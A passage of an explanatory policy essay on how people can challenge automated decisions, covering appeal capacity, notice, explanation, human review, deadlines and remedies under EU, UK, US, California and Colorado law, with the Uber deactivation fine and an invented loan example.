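Even a reviewer that poor could be useful if many more people appealed. The deployer in the earlier example wrongly refused 10,000 people, and its staff corrected 400 of those errors by reviewing 600 appeals. Suppose AI help leads 5,000 of the wrongly refused people to appeal, along with 18,000 correctly refused people. If the staff can still review only 600 appeals, chosen at random, they will correct far fewer errors.

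| | Appeals received | Appeals reviewed | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few appeals, human reviewers | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Many appeals, same human reviewers | 23,000 | 600 | About 104 |
| Many appeals, AI reviewer that catches 40% of errors | 23,000 | 23,000 | 2,000 |

The AI reviewer corrects five times as many errors as the original staff did, although it would also reverse some correct refusals. It still rejects the appeals of 3,000 people who were wrongly refused, and it can send each of them a polite, detailed letter at almost no cost. In the past, such a letter was at least a sign that someone had spent time on the case.

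Jennifer Oliva, a law professor quoted by WABE, expects an "AI arms race" in which insurers respond to better appeals with better AI. Bokhari replied that insurers had used AI against patients first, and that patients should not be left without tools. Both could be right. A patient is better off with help than without it, but one who pays $50 for a letter will still be refused if the insurer's system simply rejects appeals faster.

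## What a working process of challenge requires, and which laws require it

An insurer can truthfully tell patients that they have a right to appeal even if its software rejects every appeal within seconds. The right does little for patients unless rules specify what the insurer must disclose, who reconsiders the case, how soon, and what happens if the patient wins.

Researchers who work on "contestability by design" want deployers, while they are still building a system, to plan how people will challenge its decisions. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) argues that the EU's right to human intervention needs this preparation, because a person who steps in afterwards depends on records and controls that engineers have already built. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature and identifies five features of contestable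 systems, including human review on request and tools for outside scrutiny, and six practices for the organisations that develop and run them. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale with more than 20 criteria for rating a system.

A system with excellent explanations could get a respectable combined rating even if nobody had the power to reverse its decisions, and a person challenging a decision would still lose. If a challenge had nine steps and each step worked for 90% of the people who reached it, only 39% would get through all nine (0.9⁹).

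The applicant in the invented loan scheme needs about that many things to go right. The city refused the loan because its file on the applicant listed someone else's three missed payments.

### Notice and the record

The applicant first has to know that a computer scored them. Someone who thinks a loan officer considered their whole situation has less reason to suspect a data error and may not realise there is a score to ask about. One sentence in the refusal letter would prevent this and would be easy to add.

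In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires deployers to tell people about fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. From January 2027, Colorado and California will require deployers to notify people before using a system. The Colorado law began as Senate Bill 26-189, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). As introduced, the bill lets deployers meet this requirement with a prominent public notice or link, which applicants could easily overlook, but it also requires deployers to write to the person within 30 days of an adverse decision. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons but not to mention AI.

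A notice should also tell people what they can do about the decision. The Dutch data protection authority surveyed 1,480 residents and found that nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

Next, the applicant needs the data that went into the score, including the itemised list of missed payments. The city already has this list, so it mainly has to check the applicant's identity and protect other people's privacy. Privacy is a real concern here because the list includes part of a stranger's payment history. The city could give the month and the lender but leave out the account number. An applicant who had never borrowed from that lender could still see that the missed payment wasn't theirs.

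The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their data, provided the copy does not harm the rights of others. The Dutch authority considers this right to cover scores that an algorithm has calculated about them. US law provides less consistent access. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report has to name the bureau that supplied it, and the person then has 60 days to request a free copy. That would help if the city had bought its payment records from a bureau. If the records came from landlords or utility companies, the applicant could ask what kind of information the city had used, but the Act would not entitle them to the entries.

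### Reasons specific enough to dispute

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers public and private lenders, requires specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. However, the sample form in the federal rules includes reasons such as "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". The loan applicant really did miss one payment, so they could think that reason was fair and not challenge it, whereas a letter that mentioned four missed payments would have alerted them to the error.

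EU law requires more, but people may wait years to get it. The Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian court had ruled in that case in October 2019 that the credit assessment firm had not given CK enough information. The firm sent her nothing more, the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and in 2025 the courts were still deciding what she should receive. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving her the data behind each factor, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that were given the same value. The expert also proposed that the firm list the scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was true.

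The firm had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court also ruled on how to balance transparency against such secrets, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* describes. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This prevents a company from ending the dispute just by claiming a secret, but someone disputing a €10 phone contract may need a court to decide what they can read.

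The Dutch authority consulted on draft guidance about such explanations in April and May 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft says deployers should always provide a general explanation of how they make decisions, usually in advance. On request, they should also provide a specific explanation that covers the personal data used, the weight of each factor in that decision, and intermediate results such as scores. The draft cites an Amsterdam court that objected to vague words such as "may" and "possibly". Idaho's letters, which listed factors that might have affected a person's care budget, would have failed this standard.

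The draft also describes a Finnish man whose loan application a lender automatically refused. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. His case shows that a specific, honest answer can reveal that a decision depended on traits such as sex or native language.

Such reasons are easy to give for a simple formula but may be impossible to give for a complicated model. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority knows of no technique that adequately explains the most opaque models, and wants deployers to determine before using a model whether they will be able to explain its decisions. The authority also rejects using a language model's explanations of its own decisions, since the model cannot inspect its own parameters. If regulators enforced this, the city could not replace its formula with a language model and rely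 on the fluent letters the model produced. The authority planned to publish its final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person took part. Under Article 86, people can ask what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were, if they think the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits.

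Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the EU postponed the obligations for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists a grace period for deployers' separate duty to tell people that they are using such a system. The published changes don't include Article 86, so its date appears to stand. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains the rules for classifying them. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 is likely to face a dispute about whether it applies yet.

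### New evidence and a reviewer who can use it

Once the applicant has spotted the error, they need a way to send proof, or the city will only review the same inaccurate file again. Accepting documents takes staff time, particularly now that the city has to guard against forgeries.

The GDPR gives people the right to express their point of view, which ought to include sending evidence. US credit law is more explicit and requires credit bureaus to consider the relevant information that a person submits with a dispute.

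The evidence then has to reach someone who can change the result, not just recheck the calculation. The Colorado General Assembly's bill defines meaningful human review in unusual detail. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, and know the main factors behind the system's output and the system's limitations. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

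The Dutch authority takes a similar view. In 2025 it consulted on how to tell real human intervention from symbolic intervention. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes chapters on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. According to PPC Land (2026), the authority argued in the draft that reviewers need real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it. The authority published guidelines that July.

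Proper review is the most expensive step so far. If a review takes 45 minutes and staff cost $40 an hour, each review costs $30. Reviewing 600 appeals would cost $18,000, while reviewing all 100,000 refusals in the earlier example would cost $3 million. This is a good reason to review on request, but that approach works only if people who were wrongly refused ask for a review.

The GDPR's right to contest applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a city official seriously considered the score of 12 before refusing the loan, the applicant would lose that right, even if the score had persuaded the official. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treats a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it. Colorado's law is broader, covering any output that has more than a trivial influence on the decision.

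In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Deployers can now make most significant decisions by computer alone, although stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as automated if no person had a meaningful part in it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The UK regulator, the ICO (2026), consulted from March to May on draft guidance about the new rules.

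California's rules bind businesses but not public bodies, and generally let people opt out of automated decisions. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, and they exclude much of the data that federal credit and financial privacy laws cover. A separate California bill, SB 947, concerns automated systems in the workplace, so it would not help someone who was refused a loan.

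### Deadlines, and what happens in the meantime

A deployer that never decides an appeal has in effect rejected it. Deadlines prevent this, but the waits they allow add up. A US lender has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A credit bureau usually has another 30 days to investigate a disputed entry. The statutes that set these deadlines don't require the lender to reconsider once the bureau has corrected the file, so the applicant has to apply again and may wait another 30 days. Even if everyone met every deadline, the applicant could wait 90 days for an emergency loan they qualified for at the start.

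In the EU, a deployer normally has one month to answer a request for data or an explanation, and can take two more if the request is complex. People may need that answer before they can write their objection. A better system would send the data with the refusal, then set a review deadline based on how urgently people need the decision. Faster review requires enough staff to handle busy periods, and those staff may have little to do at other times.

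The other way to limit the harm is to suspend the decision during the challenge. An agency that wants to stop a payment can easily do this by continuing to pay, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires for welfare. Suspending a loan refusal is harder, because the lender would have to lend the money.

Suppose the city lends $1,000 provisionally to each of 100 people who appeal. Sixty turn out to qualify, so they would have received the money anyway. If half of the other 40 never repay, the city loses:

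40 × 50% × $1,000 = $20,000, or $200 per appeal

The loss would grow if people started appealing just to get the provisional loan. For most credit decisions, a review within a few days seems better. Suspending a decision is more justified when someone could lose income or care they already depend on.

None of the AI and data protection laws discussed here requires a deployer to suspend every decision that someone challenges. The GDPR lets people restrict the use of data while the deployer checks its accuracy. This might stop a city from using the disputed payments in another decision, but it does not make the city temporarily reverse its refusal.

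### Putting the decision right, for everyone it affected

An applicant who wins a challenge should receive the loan they applied for and a corrected file. If the city passed the false payment data to others, it should also tell them about the correction, because the applicant could lose a flat or a job over the same error. The remedy costs whatever the applicant should have received in the first place, plus the work of tracing where the data went.

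The GDPR requires deployers to correct inaccurate data and generally to inform those who received it. People can also claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation. Colorado's bill lets people correct inaccurate facts but does not require deployers to correct "opinions, predictions, scores". The applicant could therefore have the missed payments removed and still need the human review to get rid of the score of 12.

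The city should then look for other people with the same problem. It could rerun every refusal from the past year, leaving out missed payments that had been matched by name alone. If 5,000 people had been refused and 60 of them now scored 20 or more, staff would have to check only those 60 files. The computing would cost next to nothing, but a deployer may prefer not to look because the city might then owe 60 loans.

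Few laws clearly require an organization that corrects an error in one person's file to correct the same error in others. The GDPR comes closest, because it requires deployers to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. A city that knew its data matching was faulty would struggle to defend correcting one file and leaving the others. In the United States, credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, but lenders do not have the same duty for their own records.

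### What each law provides

| Law | Reasons | Human review | Remedy | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Yes, or other safeguards if a national law authorises the decision | Corrected data; compensation for harm from a breach | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for high-risk systems; date open to dispute | No | None specified | None in the Act; people can complain to a regulator |
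| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Information about the decision | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Corrected data; compensation for harm from a breach | Yes |
| US credit law | Yes, the main reasons | No, but bureaus must investigate disputed entries | Corrected credit file; damages for some violations | Yes, for many violations |
| California's automated-decision rules | Yes, on request, from January 2027 | Often, as an alternative to an opt-out | None specified | No |
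| Colorado's SB 26-189 | A description of the decision and the system's role, from January 2027 | Yes, where commercially reasonable | Corrected data; possible reversal after review | No new right; existing discrimination claims remain |

US credit law lets people sue a lender that gives them no reasons for refusing credit, but they can't demand that it reconsider, even if the refusal was wrong. Colorado will let them ask for reconsideration, though they won't be able to sue a lender that ignores the request.

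### Uber's deactivated drivers

On paper, the European rights are the most complete, and a recent case shows how they can work in practice. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts by computer between 2018 and 2022.

Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers when they detected possible fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare. They also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that these counted as automated decisions because no human took part and the drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The Dutch data protection authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions, according to the EDPB's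 *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Uber rejects much of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber called the policies "historic" and said it offers human reviews and appeals. Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling on it.

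The count of 126 drivers covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it leaves out everyone whom Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud, so the fine per person affected is less than the roughly €6.5 million that count would imply. The authority based the fine on the company's size. PPC Land calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover; the legal maximum is 4%.

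Uber's point about appeals raises the question of whether review after a decision is enough. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. The GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions of this kind unless an exception applies, so a later appeal cannot by itself make an unlawful deactivation lawful. Reviewing decisions first also has a practical benefit, because a driver whose account is blocked on Monday and restored on appeal on Friday has still lost four days' income.

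In a separate case brought by drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also found that Uber's deactivations were fully automated, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes. Uber had told the drivers that its decisions were final.

The regulatory case began in 2020, when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation. Uber has since stopped the practice, which protects other drivers, but the fine does not compensate the people who complained. The Swiss group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek that compensation. The fine may be reduced or cancelled, since companies have challenged or overturned close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

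Cases like this are also rare. The Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land. A regulator can resolve many complaints without a fine, but few deployers can have expected to pay one.

Article 22, the law behind the decision, may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which deployers may automate decisions. The new text would make clear that they may do so even if a person could have made the decision. The EU's institutions were still negotiating this proposal when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

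### Colorado's exchange

Colorado has changed its approach more than the EU has. Its 2024 AI law required deployers to assess their systems' impact, run a risk management programme, take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and report any they found to the attorney general. On 14 May 2026, before these duties took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the new law as a shift from internal governance to consumer notice and rights.

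People who favour prevention can see this as a bad exchange. The 2024 law already provided for notice, a chance to correct personal data and an appeal, so the state gave up the preventive duties and people gained few new rights in return. The 2024 law would also have entitled people to the principal reasons for an adverse decision, whereas the new bill, as introduced, requires a plain description of the decision and the system's role. The attorney general's rules, due by 1 January 2027, may require more detail.

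In the earlier example, appeals corrected 400 of a deployer's 10,000 wrong refusals. If an impact assessment had prevented one in 20 of those refusals, it would have spared 500 people without any of them having to complain.

The limits on the new rights strengthen this reading. Deployers must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. If a review costs $30 and a lender expects to earn $25 from a small loan, the lender might argue that reviewing a refusal is not commercially reasonable. People who need small loans are often poor, so those with the most to lose could have the weakest right to review. The three-factor test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* at least requires a court to consider how the decision affects the person.

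Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and generally must give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. A lender that ignored the loan applicant could therefore wait for a warning, then hold the review and avoid a penalty, by which time the emergency would probably be over.

Goodwin offers a more favourable reading, in which Colorado stopped prescribing how to prevent discrimination but kept the incentive to prevent it. The new law removes exemptions for banks and other regulated lenders, and it covers systems with less influence over decisions than the old law required. It also divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to their fault, and prevents either from using a contract to pass its share to the other. This gives companies a reason to test their systems, if only to show that they took care.

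That incentive depends on someone bringing a claim. A person can sue under existing discrimination law only if they suspect discrimination, and a description of the system's role may give them no reason to suspect it. The companies most likely to be sued will be those with well-informed or well-organised customers and employees. The preventive duties would have applied even where nobody was likely to sue, although they would also have needed enforcement.

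The new law may still serve the loan applicant better than the old duties would have. Those duties concerned discrimination, so a city that matched payment records by name could have passed an impact assessment unless someone noticed that this harmed groups in which many people share a surname. A right to see and correct the data addresses the applicant's problem directly. It is less clear that the applicant could use this right against a city, because the bill covers essential government services but defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado".

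It will be hard to tell from official figures which reading is right. From January 2028, the Colorado General Assembly's bill requires the attorney general to report each year how many enforcement actions the state has brought and how many deployers it has given time to comply. The bill does not require deployers to publish how many requests for review they receive, how many they refuse as commercially unreasonable, or how many decisions they reverse.
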